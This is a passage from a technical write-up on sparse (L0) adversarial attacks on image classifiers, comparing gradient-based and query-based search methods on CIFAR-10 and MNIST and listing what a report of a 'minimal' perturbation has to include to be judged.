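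*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error in the gradient's prediction. When an attack changes one greyscale pixel, the true change in the margin (the correct class's lead) differs from the predicted change by at most λ/2, where λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change along that pixel. If λ is 1 and the gradient predicts a drop of 0.1, the margin could rise by as much as 0.4.

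A simple model in the same paper shows that if an attack tests each move, a gradient that contains no information slows the search but doesn't send it in the wrong direction. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which would help the attack. The attack changes 20 pixels at a time and succeeds once ten of them are helpful. If the gradient contains no information and the attack accepts every move, it succeeds on average at most once in about 70 million steps. If it swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only swaps that reduce the margin, it needs about 300 steps.

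Experiments on two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks are consistent with this. sPGD, an attack that follows the gradient and accepts every step, failed on 75% to 84% of images. Sparse-RS, which tries random swaps and keeps the useful ones, failed on 35% to 61%. On these networks, the pixels the gradient ranked highest tended to be the less useful ones.

Pointwise has similar protection because it tests every reset on the real classifier, but it isn't always the stronger attack. On the network trained against L2 attacks, PGD₀ reduced robust accuracy to 34.0%, compared with 73.0% for Pointwise. An evaluation should therefore include both kinds of attack. If the hard-label attack often does better, the gradient attack's results are a poor measure of that network's robustness.

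### How to judge a reported "minimal" perturbation

A reader can judge such a claim only if the report includes enough detail about the search:

- The norm and its units. For L0 on colour images, the report should say whether it counts pixels or channel values. Levine and Feizi's ImageNet certificate covers 16 whole pixels, while a competing method's certificate covered a single channel value.
- The starting example, including how the attack found it and whether every method in a comparison used the same one.
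- The order and size of the groups, the step sizes, the acceptance rule and the stopping rule, with the number of runs that each stopping rule ended.
- The number of queries, including those for finding the start and for all restarts. For a classifier that votes, the cost of each query matters too. One Pointwise pass over 784 pixels of Levine and Feizi's classifier takes 7.84 million evaluations of the underlying network.
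- The spread over restarts. If the best of ten runs changes 8 pixels and a typical run changes 15, more restarts might well find something smaller.
- The success rate beside the median. On MNIST, Pointwise had a lower mean than CornerSearch, 8.8 pixels compared with 9.2, but it also failed on more images. Counting each failure as infinitely large removes this advantage.
- The comparison that supports the claim, whether a solver, a certificate or other attacks. If a solver timed out on some images, the report should give their number and keep them separate from the solved ones.

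The wording of a result should match the evidence. Croce and Hein's figures would support this statement: "With ten restarts, Pointwise succeeded on 92.4% of the MNIST images and changed a median of 8 pixels, which is an upper bound on the median minimum for those images." The results could also be called "1-minimal" if a final pass confirmed that no single changed pixel can be reset while keeping the image adversarial. Saying "the minimum is 8 pixels" would require a proof that no adversarial example changes 7 or fewer.
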